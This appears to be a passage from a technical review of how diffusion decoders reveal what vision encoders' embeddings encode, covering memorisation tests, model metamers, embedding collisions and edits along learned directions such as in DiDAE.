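Here $t$ is a possible label for the hidden object and $o_k$ is a tag. If stoves appear in the backgrounds of microwave pictures 50 times as often as in backgrounds generally, the tag "stove" multiplies the score for "microwave" by 50. For the black swan, Kokhlikyan and colleagues show that the control encoder and the ResNet-50 both predict "water snake", while naive Bayes predicts "fish".

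On VICReg and Barlow Twins encoders trained on 300,000 pictures, the test with the ResNet-50 gave scores similar to those of the two-encoder test. DINO again scored much lower. In the naive Bayes test, the déjà vu score fell as the classifier received more tags. The encoder under test was the same each time, but the estimate of correlation improved, so the test attributed less to memorisation. A poor reference model therefore makes an encoder appear to have memorised more than it has.

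The tests agree much less about individual pictures. The sets of pictures that different reference models labelled correctly overlapped by only about 40%, even when the models were all self-supervised encoders. The ResNet-50 correctly labelled only 58% of the pictures that three such encoders all got right. The same picture can therefore count as memorised with one reference model and correlated with another. The original study defines correlation by what other encoders would be likely to do, but its test used only one. The average rates hold up reasonably well, but calling a particular photograph memorised would require nearly all of several reference encoders to fail on it.

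Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested the released versions of the three encoders. All three showed some memorisation, though less than the copies trained on 300,000 pictures, and VICReg and Barlow Twins again showed more than DINO. The researchers suggest that the released encoders generalise better because they were trained on more pictures. This explanation may be right, but Meehan and colleagues had found almost no change in VICReg's score between 100,000 and 500,000 training pictures. The released encoders had also trained on the 500,000 ImageNet pictures used to find neighbours, while the copies had not, and it is hard to predict which way this might bias the comparison.

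### Captions and unusual pictures

Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the idea to CLIP-type models. They start with a training picture's caption instead of a crop and use its embedding to retrieve pictures from a public set. They then check whether the retrieved pictures contain objects from the original, including ones the caption doesn't mention. A second CLIP model, trained on other image-caption pairs, is the control.

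Kokhlikyan and colleagues also reduced the computation this test needs by replacing the second CLIP model with an existing text model that finds similar captions. They measure precision as the share of predicted objects that were in the original picture. They then report a precision gap, which is the share of training pairs on which the tested model has the higher precision, minus the share on which the reference does. For a CLIP model trained on 40 million pairs, the gap was 0.06 with a second CLIP model as reference and 0.07 with the text model. A released CLIP model trained on YFCC15M, a public collection of captioned photographs, also had a gap of 0.07.

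The agreement depends on the settings. Those figures come from retrieving ten pictures per caption. In a comparison that retrieved 100, the gap was 0.054 with the second CLIP model but 0.19 with the text model, which would suggest more than three times as much memorisation. Small gaps measured with the text model are therefore uncertain.

*Captured by Captions* (2025) raises a different objection, that counting objects misses other things a model could memorise, such as spatial relationships and visual patterns. It proposes CLIPMem, a measure that works directly on the model's output vectors. CLIPMem should cover more kinds of memorisation, but it doesn't identify which part of a picture someone could recover.

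Memorisation also matters for ordinary decoding experiments, in which the whole picture goes into the encoder. If part of a training picture is hidden or blurred, the encoder may fill in what the pixels do not show, and every sample may then contain the added detail. Researchers therefore need pictures that are new to both the encoder and the decoder. The ImageNet validation pictures in the RCDM study were new to both. This is much harder to guarantee for encoders trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, especially with well-known images.

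*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports that encoders memorise atypical pictures more than typical ones, and that different self-supervised methods memorise largely the same pictures. Two encoders that share training data could therefore produce the same hidden detail from memory, so their agreement would not show that the detail was visible in the input.

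## Model metamers: unlike images with matching embeddings

An encoder accepts any grid of pixels, and most grids look like television static. Images that share an embedding can therefore include some that a diffusion decoder would never generate. Researchers find such images by adjusting pixels directly, and some look nothing like the photograph whose embedding they share.

### The natural part of a level set

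Bordes and colleagues explain RCDM with a diagram of two overlapping sets, the level set $\mathcal{S}(h)$ and the set $\mathcal{M}$ of all natural-looking images. Gradient descent on the pixels finds images in $\mathcal{S}(h)$ but outside $\mathcal{M}$, while RCDM is meant to sample from the overlap, $\mathcal{M} \cap \mathcal{S}(h)$.

That overlap is a tiny part of the level set. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a ResNet-50 backbone outputs 2,048 numbers. For small changes $\Delta$ to a picture, the encoder behaves almost like a linear map:

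$$f(x+\Delta) \approx f(x) + J\Delta$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ has 2,048 rows and 150,528 columns. At least 148,480 independent directions therefore satisfy $J\Delta = 0$, and a small step in any of them leaves the embedding almost unchanged. Very few of these directions lead to another plausible photograph, and a diffusion decoder varies the image only along those.

### Noise that matches a photograph

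Two lights with different mixes of wavelengths can look exactly the same colour. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers, and Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks. They started from noise and adjusted its pixels for 24,000 steps to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

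where $A$ is the set of activations that a photograph produces at one layer and $A'$ is the set that the adjusted noise produces. Nothing in this formula favours natural images. They kept a result only if its activations matched the photograph's more closely than those of random pairs of training images did, and if the network put both images in the same one of 16 categories.

They tested five standard object classifiers, five networks trained on larger datasets, and four self-supervised networks: SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and IPCL. For each network they made metamers at several layers, from early to late. In each experiment, about 20 people saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then chose one of 16 icons, such as a dog or a knife.

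People identified about 89% of photographs correctly in a laboratory pilot, and did at least as well in the main experiments online. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. For the last layers, accuracy fell close to the 6% expected from guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. Self-supervised and supervised networks gave similar results. Imperfect matching is unlikely to explain the low accuracy, because the activations were often almost perfectly correlated and the remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people recognised.

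RCDM also decodes embeddings from SimCLR's ResNet-50 backbone, and those samples keep the animal and even its pose. The two results are compatible because recognizable images and noise-like ones can have the same embedding, and each method is built to find a different kind. Drawing a thousand more samples from RCDM would not produce the noise-like images, so it would not reveal that the network is invariant to the change from one kind to the other.

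Many of these invariances are specific to one network. Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which also mostly failed to recognise the late-layer ones. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), an image made to match four convolutional networks at once stayed recognisable even at late layers, though recognisability was measured with classifiers, not people. The same approach failed with four standard vision transformers.

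Ono, Yamashita and colleagues measured this on a larger scale in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026). They used 80 networks from 15 design families to predict brain responses to pictures, then made 9,000 metamers that preserved one family's predictions. They scored the error as 0 if the predictions were identical and 1 if they differed as much as those for two unrelated pictures. The average error was 0.09 within the family and 0.41 in other families. An invariance found in one encoder may therefore hold only partly in another, even if both predict the same brain data.

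### One photograph with another's embedding

Metamers that look like static are easy to dismiss. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, made images that look like ordinary photographs. They started from one photograph, $x_0$, and adjusted it to match the embedding of an unrelated one:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x_0+\Delta) - f(x_{\text{target}})\rVert^2$$

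Their main encoder was the image part of ImageBind, a large CLIP-type vision transformer with 1,024 outputs. The changes to the images were so faint that the researchers multiplied them by 50 to make them visible in print. An unmodified classifier labelled the altered cat images as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. The method also worked on other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin.

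A faint change to an image can move its embedding a long way because the change is spread over so many colour values. If every value moves by one level out of 255, nobody will notice, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the total length of the change is $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.5$. A change of that length can have a large effect if it follows the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive. Salman and colleagues found that the embedding changed about 100 times faster along the directions their method chose than along random ones, and about 10,000 times faster than along directions where $J\Delta$ is zero.

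Later tests suggest that these examples are not rare. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024) used 1,000 randomly chosen images per dataset, with no selection afterwards, and reports 0% classification accuracy on the altered images. On medical images, *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell to between 5% and 6%, although the embeddings matched only approximately. In two datasets, the altered images had cosine similarities of 0.84 and 0.77 to their targets, compared with 0.34 and 0.37 to their originals. These matches were close enough to change a diagnosis but too loose to show that the encoder ignores any fine detail.

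These collisions show a weakness in the re-encoding check. The altered cat and the racing car both look natural and have nearly the same embedding, although ImageBind gives unaltered cats and racing cars distinct embeddings. The faint pattern in the altered cat cancels that difference. A pair of pictures therefore supports a claim about photographs only if neither contains a pattern computed from the encoder.

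RCDM's samples probably meet this condition, because RCDM never uses the encoder's gradients when generating images. The guided sampler of Shirahama and colleagues uses them at every step, so some of its very close matches may depend on such patterns. One could test this by blurring a sample slightly, or adding a little random noise, and encoding it again. If its embedding moves much further than a real photograph's does after the same change, the match is suspect.

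### What "encoded" can mean

A useful definition of when an embedding encodes an attribute has to specify which images count. If every image with that embedding had to have the attribute, then because of late-layer metamers, SimCLR's backbone would not encode even the type of object, although a linear probe can identify it in most photographs.

Mutual information weights each image by how often it occurs. Suppose all natural pictures near some embedding show cats, and one in a billion pictures near it is a noise metamer. The remaining uncertainty about whether a picture shows a cat is about 0.00000003 bits. If someone supplies noise metamers until they make up a tenth of the pictures near that embedding, the uncertainty rises to 0.47 bits, even though the encoder hasn't changed.

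A good decoder should draw racing cars from the embedding of Salman and colleagues' altered cat picture, even though the picture shows a cat. Decoded samples can therefore show what an embedding encodes without showing what a person would see in the input.

Onoo and colleagues propose a definition that allows for this, in which a feature vector represents whatever a chosen readout procedure recovers from it, regardless of which image produced the vector. If the readout is a diffusion decoder, the embedding of the altered cat image represents a racing car and, in their terms, misrepresents the input.

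They recovered pictures from heavily perturbed features, so many vectors can lead back to one picture. This is the reverse of a metamer, where different pictures share a vector. They measure tolerance to perturbation as "representation size", the greatest distance the features can move while the reconstruction stays close to the original. In VGG19, it was larger for pictures the network classified correctly than for those it misclassified, with eight pictures in each group. It was zero for images of random noise. The zero may partly reflect the readout, which used Deep Image Prior to suppress fine-grained artefacts and so might reproduce noise poorly from any features.

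Under this definition, the same vector can represent different things depending on the readout. A diffusion decoder may recover a dog from the late-layer features of a dog photograph, while gradient descent without a prior may recover static. Anyone who says the dog is "encoded" should therefore name the readout, much as anyone making a claim about usable information has to name the family of predictors. Onoo and colleagues' accurate recoveries came mostly from lower and middle layers, where metamers are also recognisable, so their results don't contradict those of Feather and colleagues.

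### If the encoder only ever receives photographs

A strong reply to all of this is that an encoder in a photo search engine receives photographs, so only the natural images in the level set affect its results. Unconstrained optimisation searches an enormous space for exceptions that no camera would produce. On this view, a diffusion decoder is right to leave out unnatural images, because including them would make nearly every attribute seem discarded.

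The evidence supports this reply. In Salman and colleagues' work, random changes to an image moved its embedding about 100 times less than calculated changes did, so ordinary camera noise is unlikely to make a cat's embedding match a racing car's. Feather and colleagues point out that networks often agree with people about natural images but differ on unusual ones, particularly those derived from the network itself. They also found no significant correlation between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how well it classified degraded or stylised pictures, which are unusual images it might meet in use (−0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks).

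Salman and colleagues object that even the largest dataset covers the space of possible inputs very sparsely, so good benchmark scores don't predict a model's behaviour across that space. This is true, but it matters only if the model receives inputs from the rest of the space. The objection therefore doesn't undermine a description of what an encoder keeps from ordinary photographs.

The reply fails when somebody chooses the input to get a particular result, for example by altering a banned picture so that an embedding-based filter lets it through. It also fails without bad intent when software optimises images to produce a desired embedding, because the optimiser will use any pattern that lowers its loss. The reply also does not help with claims that a network has learned the same invariances as people. Those claims are about how the network works, so it is fair to test them on images it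 would rarely receive.

A more ordinary failure occurs when the decoder was trained on different kinds of images from those the encoder is used on. Hospital scans are natural inputs for a medical encoder, but a decoder trained on ImageNet has hardly learned to generate them. If the two were paired, the samples would show the overlap of the level set with the wrong $\mathcal{M}$, as happened with the Cityscapes masks.

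### How the search changes the verdict

In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) show that results depend heavily on which images in the level set one examines. They made matching images without any constraint, with a penalty that favoured natural-looking images, and with a penalty that favoured images unlike the original. They asked people whether each unconstrained image looked more like the original photograph or the noise it started from.

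People chose the photograph only 5% of the time with a standard ResNet-50, but 99.5% of the time with an adversarially trained one, which had learned to classify deliberately misleading pictures correctly. This difference was less clear in the other searches. The penalty for unnatural images gave the standard network's results some of the original's colours, and the opposite penalty made even the adversarially trained network's results look nothing like the original.

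A diffusion decoder applies a much stronger preference for natural images than either team's penalties did. Feather and colleagues avoided such preferences because they can hide how far a network's invariances differ from human ones. When they added a smoothness penalty, people recognised more of the metamers, but the activations tended to match less well. Two encoders could therefore produce equally convincing diffusion samples even if unconstrained matching gave a clear photograph for one and static for the other. Nanda and colleagues recommend unconstrained matching for comparing models, which seems right for studying robustness or similarity to human vision, but it would be a poor way to test whether an encoder keeps the background of a holiday photo.

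### Testing generated images on people

One can also search the natural part of the level set instead of sampling it at random. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, did something similar with the 2016 image generator of Dosovitskiy and Brox. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the generator's 4,096 inputs to make an image as different as possible from a reference image while preserving the response of one output unit, such as the unit for cups. When they measured the difference in pixels, the search mostly changed brightness and contrast. When they measured it in a middle layer, the search changed texture, and when they measured it in a late layer, the search changed pose.

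Twenty-five people then tried to recognise the images. Those from an adversarially trained network were easier to recognise, but this advantage shrank when the search maximised differences in deep layers. These images don't belong to an embedding's level set, because one unit's response is a far weaker constraint than a whole embedding, and even that response fell by about a third in the first test. But the approach would suit diffusion decoders, since a search could show how different two natural pictures can be while their embeddings still match, whereas nine random samples show only typical members of the natural part.

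*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) uses human judges to test MetamerGen, a version of Stable Diffusion that receives patch tokens from a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Forty-five people each viewed a series of scenes, fixating on one to ten spots per scene. During a five-second pause, MetamerGen generated a new picture from the tokens at those spots and the tokens of a blurred copy of the scene. The participants then saw either the original or the generated picture for 200 milliseconds and judged whether it was the same as the scene they had just viewed.

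Participants accepted 29.4% of the generated pictures as the same. When MetamerGen used randomly chosen spots instead of the viewed ones, 12 other people accepted 27.7%, which is not a significant difference. In a follow-up with ten new participants, the acceptance rate was 54.5% with both sets of tokens, 45.8% with only the blurred scene and 8.4% with only the viewed spots. The overall layout evidently mattered more than the sharp details. The rate with both sets of tokens nearly doubled between the two experiments, so it must depend heavily on the participants or on the other pictures in the test.

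These pictures are metamers of what people remember about a scene, but not necessarily of DINOv2. MetamerGen leaves out most of the sharp tokens, and people can accept two pictures as the same even if their DINOv2 embeddings are far apart. To study the encoder, researchers could decode the complete embedding, keep only the samples whose own embeddings are close to it, and ask people to compare those samples with the original. If people consistently noticed a changed background, that would show, using only natural-looking pictures, that the encoder is insensitive to a difference people can see.

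## Editing an embedding and decoding the result

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decoded an embedding unchanged and compared the samples, but they can also edit part of it first. They decode the original vector $h$ and an edited vector $h'$ from the same noise, then compare the two images. If the sampler adds no further noise, only the edit can cause a difference. *FORCE* (2026), which describes a system for predicting how objects in a video would move under changed conditions, uses this method for illustrations. The decoder draws the edited and unedited versions of a clip from the same initial noise, so any differences between them come only from the predicted positions.

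Sharing the noise also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose an edit raises the share of samples with a blue sky from 50% to 60%. With 100 independent samples from each embedding, counts of 50 and 60 could easily differ by chance. If both sets of samples start from the same 100 noise arrays, and the edit turns ten grey skies blue and no blue skies grey, the chance of all ten changes going the same way by luck is 1 in 512.

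### Masking the dimensions that neighbours share

Bordes and colleagues edited embeddings from SimCLR's backbone, starting with a picture of a dog wearing clothes. They found the picture's nearest neighbours in embedding space, identified the dimensions that were most often non-zero among them, and set those dimensions to zero in the dog's embedding. RCDM decoded the edited embedding into images of various clothes, with no dog and none of the original background. Only one dog among the neighbours wore clothes, so the dimensions that encoded clothing were rarely non-zero in that group and were left unchanged. When the researchers replaced the zeroed dimensions with values from the embedding of an unclothed dog's picture, RCDM generated images of that dog in various clothes.

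This result shows that the clothes and the dog occupy partly different dimensions, which plain samples cannot show. But on another dog picture, the same procedure removed the background and left the dog. Masking the least common dimensions of that picture changed the dog's breed and kept the background. Dimensions that are common among neighbours therefore have no fixed meaning. They may record both the dog and the grass if the neighbours are all dogs on grass, but perhaps only the dog if the neighbours are dogs in many places.

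A vector with many entries set to zero may also be unlike any embedding the decoder trained on. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal vectors away from their natural distribution, which can be harmless or can distort the conclusions. Bordes and colleagues describe the new backgrounds of the second dog as unnatural and conclude that the information about the background was gone, but an unfamiliar vector could also produce odd backgrounds. A control that masked an equal number of randomly chosen dimensions would have shown how much of the effect comes from damaging the embedding in general.

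### Why adding "bald" can make a face male

An attribute may not correspond to a single dimension of the embedding, so many researchers edit by adding a vector, called a direction, to the whole embedding. Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) did this in *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models*, using a diffusion decoder trained on 768-dimensional DINO embeddings of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. To give a face blond hair, they averaged the embeddings of all blond faces and added the average to that face's embedding. Adding the average for bald faces could also make the face male, which they attribute to the data containing more bald men than bald women.

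That is probably right, but the data could have had this effect in several places, beginning with the direction itself. Suppose the encoder keeps baldness and sex completely separate and adds one vector for each, $u_{\text{bald}}$ and $u_{\text{male}}$, to a common starting point $\mu$. If the other attributes average out, the mean embedding of the bald faces is

$$\bar{h}_{\text{bald}} = \mu + u_{\text{bald}} + P(\text{male} \mid \text{bald})\,u_{\text{male}}$$

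If nearly all the bald people are men, adding this mean adds nearly the whole male vector. The face should then turn male even with a faultless encoder and a faultless decoder. Subtracting the mean of the faces that are not bald helps, but it leaves

$$u_{\text{bald}} + \big[P(\text{male} \mid \text{bald}) - P(\text{male} \mid \text{not bald})\big]\,u_{\text{male}}$$

About 42% of CelebA's faces are male, so more than half of the male vector would remain.

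White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, found this problem with smiles in generators that predate diffusion models. Men make up 35% of the smiling faces in CelebA and 48% of the others. White computed a smile direction by subtracting the mean of the non-smiling faces from the mean of the smiling ones, and using it to remove a smile also made faces look more male. White then repeated some of the pictures to balance smiling and sex, and the recomputed direction no longer had this effect. The encoder and decoder had not changed, so the problem came from how White first computed the direction.

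If an edit along a clean direction for baldness still produces a male face, there are two possible explanations. The encoder may store baldness and sex together, so that no direction changes one without the other. Or the decoder may never have learned to draw a bald woman. If every bald person in the decoder's training set is a man, one decoder might draw a bald woman from an embedding that specifies "bald" and "female", and another might draw a man. Both would have the same training loss, because no such embedding occurs in training. Which decoder a researcher gets depends on the network's design and on chance during training, so its samples cannot show whether the encoder or the training data joined the attributes.

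Encoding photographs of bald women and testing whether a probe predicts both baldness and sex correctly can settle the question. Another option is to compute the direction from pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect, as White did for blur. CelebA's own "blurry" labels gave a direction that also changed brightness, apparently because labellers were more likely to call dark pictures blurry. White then blurred a large set of pictures artificially, encoded both versions, and subtracted one mean embedding from the other. This direction sharpened faces without brightening them. The same approach would work for baldness with carefully retouched photographs, though removing hair convincingly is much harder than adding blur.

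Some editing systems deliberately preserve correlations between features. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents one that lets users switch concepts on or off in a picture. Preserving correlations makes sense if the aim is a plausible picture, but it would hide whether an encoder stores two attributes together or separately.

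### How DiDAE makes an edit

The most thorough attempt to check such edits is DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders), described by Bender, Kunz and colleagues in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026). They built it to find the features an image classifier relies on, including shortcuts such as recognising a boat by the water around it. DiDAE changes one component of a picture's embedding, decodes the result, and tests whether the classifier's decision changes.

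Its encoder is frozen and its decoder trains on the encoder's embeddings, much as in RCDM. The new part is a dictionary, a list of directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of length one, which describes each embedding as an average embedding plus a certain amount $c_k$ of each direction:

$$h \approx \bar{h} + \sum_k c_k v_k$$

If labels are available, orthogonal Procrustes finds perpendicular directions such that the embeddings' coordinates along them match the labels as closely as possible. Singular vectors don't require labels. They are the directions in which the embeddings vary most, but they may not correspond to anything a person would name. A sparse autoencoder, also trained without labels, learns more directions than the embedding has numbers and represents each picture with only a few of them. For ImageNet, Bender and colleagues used a public set of 6,144 such directions for CLIP embeddings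 of 768 numbers.

An edit replaces the amount $c_k$ with a new amount $c_k'$:

$$h' = h + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k$$

The size of the change strongly affects the result. In an earlier version of the work, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) reversed the sign of $c_k$ or moved the embedding an equal distance to the other side of the classifier's boundary, whether or not real pictures had such values. The later version instead moves $c_k$ to the smallest or largest value found for that component in a validation set. In a test on CelebA, small fixed steps barely changed the pictures and large ones made them look unnatural, while the limits taken from the data avoided both problems.

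These limits apply to each component separately. An edit can combine an amount of "bald" that is normal for one face in the data with an amount of "male" that is normal for another, even if no face has both. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the edited embedding as a whole has no such constraint, so DiDAE still has the problem of the bald woman.

To edit a particular photograph $x_0$, DiDAE also has to recover noise from which the decoder would reproduce it. DDIM inversion, which unCLIP uses, loses some fine detail. For most of their results, the researchers instead add noise to the photograph independently at every level and calculate what random contribution $n_t$ would take the sampler from each noisy version to the next:

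$$n_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - m_t(x_t, h)}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $m_t(x_t,h)$ is the prediction of the next version of the image before the decoder adds noise. Reusing the stored $n_t$ with the original $h$ returns the photograph almost exactly, while changing $h$ to $h'$ gives the edited picture.

The stored noise preserves much of the pose, layout and texture, which is useful for editing but limits what one can conclude. If the background stays the same after an edit, the noise may have kept it there, as with unCLIP's variations. The noise can also suppress the edit, so an unchanged picture is weak evidence that a direction has no meaning. With the ImageNet decoder, starting from the noisiest version leaves so much of the photograph in the stored noise that changing the embedding has little effect. Bender and colleagues therefore treat the starting level as a setting to adjust. They also use moderate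 guidance on ImageNet ($\tau = 1$ in the notation used earlier), which amplifies the effect of the edit.

### Three tests for each edit

DiDAE can rank all the directions in a dictionary by how often they change a classifier's decisions. It first fits a simple linear imitation of the classifier, $P(h) = w \cdot h + b$, whose sign gives the predicted class. Moving along $v_k$ changes this score by $(c_k' - c_k)\,w \cdot v_k$, so the edit reaches the boundary between the classes if

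$$|c_k' - c_k| \;\ge\; \frac{|P(h)|}{|w \cdot v_k|}$$

For example, with a score of 2 and $w \cdot v_k = 0.5$, the amount has to change by at least 4. Bender and colleagues call a successful edit a latent flip. Checking for a latent flip takes almost no compute, but it tests only the imitation.

They then decode every edit that passes and run the real classifier on the resulting picture. If the classifier's decision also changes, they re-encode the picture and check whether the amount of component $k$ moved in the intended direction. An edit counts as a verified flip only if it passes all three tests.

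An experiment with a planted shortcut shows how much difference decoding makes. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, using only fireboats for which the dictionary's water-jet direction was active and lifeboats for which it was not. The water-jet direction ranked first, with 444 latent flips, of which 109 changed the real classifier's decision and 92 were verified. A direction named "hertfordshire" would have ranked second without decoding because it had 309 latent flips, but only four were verified.

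For the water jet, most of the losses came from running the real classifier on the decoded pictures, and re-encoding removed only another 17. Re-encoding is a lenient test, since any movement in the right direction, however small, passes. If the pictures had changed in ways unrelated to water jets, about half would still have passed by chance. 84% passed, so the decoder was clearly responding to the edit, but a single verified picture is weak evidence. The test also doesn't measure the other components, which may have moved much more than the intended one.

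### Freight cars and railway tracks

In their main example, Bender and colleagues looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. The classifier used DINOv3 features to distinguish ImageNet's freight cars from its passenger cars, while DiDAE edited CLIP embeddings. An edit could therefore affect the classifier's output only by changing the decoded picture.

The most active direction in these pictures is named "trains", which doesn't show how the classifier tells the two classes apart. Four directions in the ranking had verified flips. The top one, "bin", changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason for the class to change. The second, "tracks", had 40 verified flips and revealed a new shortcut based on railway tracks. The third was graffiti, which earlier research had already identified as a spurious feature for freight cars.

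An automatic labelling tool named the directions, and the decoded pictures showed that several names were misleading. The direction named "bin" affects the shape of a railway car. The one named "tracks" produced a central view down a receding railway line, often with no car in the picture. The classifier labelled even the pictures without a car as freight cars.

This complicates the claim about a shortcut. An edit that replaces a passenger car with an empty track removes every sign of the car, and the classifier must still output one of its two labels. The 40 flips show that it tends to label such scenes "freight car", but not that adding rails beneath a passenger car would change its answer. Pasting rails into otherwise unchanged photographs would test that directly.

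Bender and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut. They added pictures edited along the tracks direction to the training set, keeping the original photographs' labels, and continued training the classifier. Its average accuracy across four groups (freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which cut the error by about a fifth.

This is a small improvement in absolute terms. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting the freight car error alone would raise the average by 0.9 points, slightly more than the whole improvement. The result is consistent with a successful repair, but the test set is too small to establish one. The planted shortcut gives better evidence, because accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on boats without a water jet and only from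 98.8% to 99.3% on boats with one, as expected if the classifier had stopped relying on the jet.

### What a direction's name is worth

The names given to directions in sparse autoencoders are often misleading. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) gave two scores to each of 65,536 directions learned from a CLIP encoder. The first measured how well the direction's activity matched a named concept. For the second, they set the direction to a high value, passed the edited embedding to a language model that describes images, and compared the model's answer with the name. Only 18.8% of the directions were above average on both scores.

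That is close to what one would expect if the scores were unrelated. About 38.7% of the directions were above average for their match with a name and 43.9% for their effect, so 17.0% would be in both groups if the scores were independent. A direction with a clear name was therefore only slightly more likely than any other to have the effect its name suggests. When Kulkarni and colleagues edited embeddings for an unCLIP decoder, the directions from the ordinary sparse autoencoder also often produced noisy images.

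*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) reports a more favourable result. Daujotas trained a sparse autoencoder on 1.4 million CLIP embeddings, added each direction to the same template picture, and decoded the edits with Kandinsky 2.2, a public diffusion model. A person judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen results clearly showed the intended change. However, these edits used 7.5 times the largest amount found in any embedding, far beyond the limits that DiDAE sets. Such strong edits make it easier to see how a direction affects the decoder, but they are a poor guide to its effect at the levels that occur in real pictures.

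### Tests with known factors

Nobody knows the correct list of directions for real photographs, so Bender and colleagues also used two synthetic datasets. In one of them, Square, each picture shows a small square on a plain background, varying only in the square's brightness, the background's brightness, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. DiDAE found a direction for each of the four when given labels. Without labels, singular vectors separated the two kinds of brightness but mixed the two positions. This is a general weakness of using singular vectors. If a square is equally likely to move any distance across or up, the two diagonals account for as much variation as the horizontal and vertical axes, so the data provide no basis for choosing between the two pairs.

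Sparse Numbers is a harder test because each picture contains about four three-digit numbers out of a possible 1,000, and a sparse autoencoder has to find a direction for each number. In the published examples, switching off one direction erased its number and left the others in place. The researchers kept an example only if re-encoding confirmed that exactly the chosen component had switched off, so the examples show that clean edits are possible but not how often they occur. In a version where 713 usually appeared alongside 128, the number the classifier was meant to detect, the directions for those two numbers ranked first, and no other direction had any verified flips.

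These tests show that the procedure works when the directions exist, but not that such directions exist in CLIP or DINO. Bender and colleagues trained the encoders for both datasets to predict the known factors, which practically guarantees a direction for each factor. The fireboat test has a similar limitation, because they used the same dictionary direction to introduce the shortcut and to look for it. A shortcut that no single direction describes would be harder to find.

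On ImageNet, far fewer latent flips remained after decoding than on the simpler datasets, and many of the edits that did remain changed the whole scene. Bender and colleagues suggest that images of faces vary continuously while railway scenes fall into many separate kinds, so the decoder may have to jump from one kind to another, but they did not test this. They also point out that their CelebA measurements favour DiDAE, because the encoder that judged whether an edit had changed only hair colour or only sex was trained on the same labels as the dictionary.

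### Edits and the decoder's prior

An edit can show that an attribute doesn't stay fixed across samples merely because the decoder draws it by default. If moving the embedding along one direction turns blue skies grey while the noise stays the same, the decoder's choice of sky must depend on the embedding. The decoder could learn this dependence only because skies and embeddings were related in its training data. But the relation may be indirect. For example, the direction may encode rain, and rainy pictures usually have grey skies. Testing whether a particular photo's embedding encodes that photo's own sky still requires comparing the decoded images with the original or changing the input picture.

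Edits that have no visible effect show much less, and the stored noise is only one reason. An encoder may also record the same attribute along several directions. Bender and colleagues compared their repair, which retrains on edited pictures, with deleting the spurious direction from the embedding and retraining a linear classifier. On CelebA, their repair closed 70.6% of the gap to perfect accuracy, while deletion closed 22.6%. They attribute the difference to other directions that still carry the deleted attribute. A decoder could also use those directions, and keep drawing the attribute after an edit sets its main direction to zero.

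The decoder's prior also determines what else changes when an attribute is edited. Editing an embedding to specify more "tracks" may produce an empty line seen from the middle because photographs of that kind are the nearest match in the decoder's training data, even if the embedding doesn't specify that view. Repeating the edit with a decoder trained on other railway pictures, much as in the Cityscapes experiment, would help show whether the car disappeared because of the embedding or the decoder.
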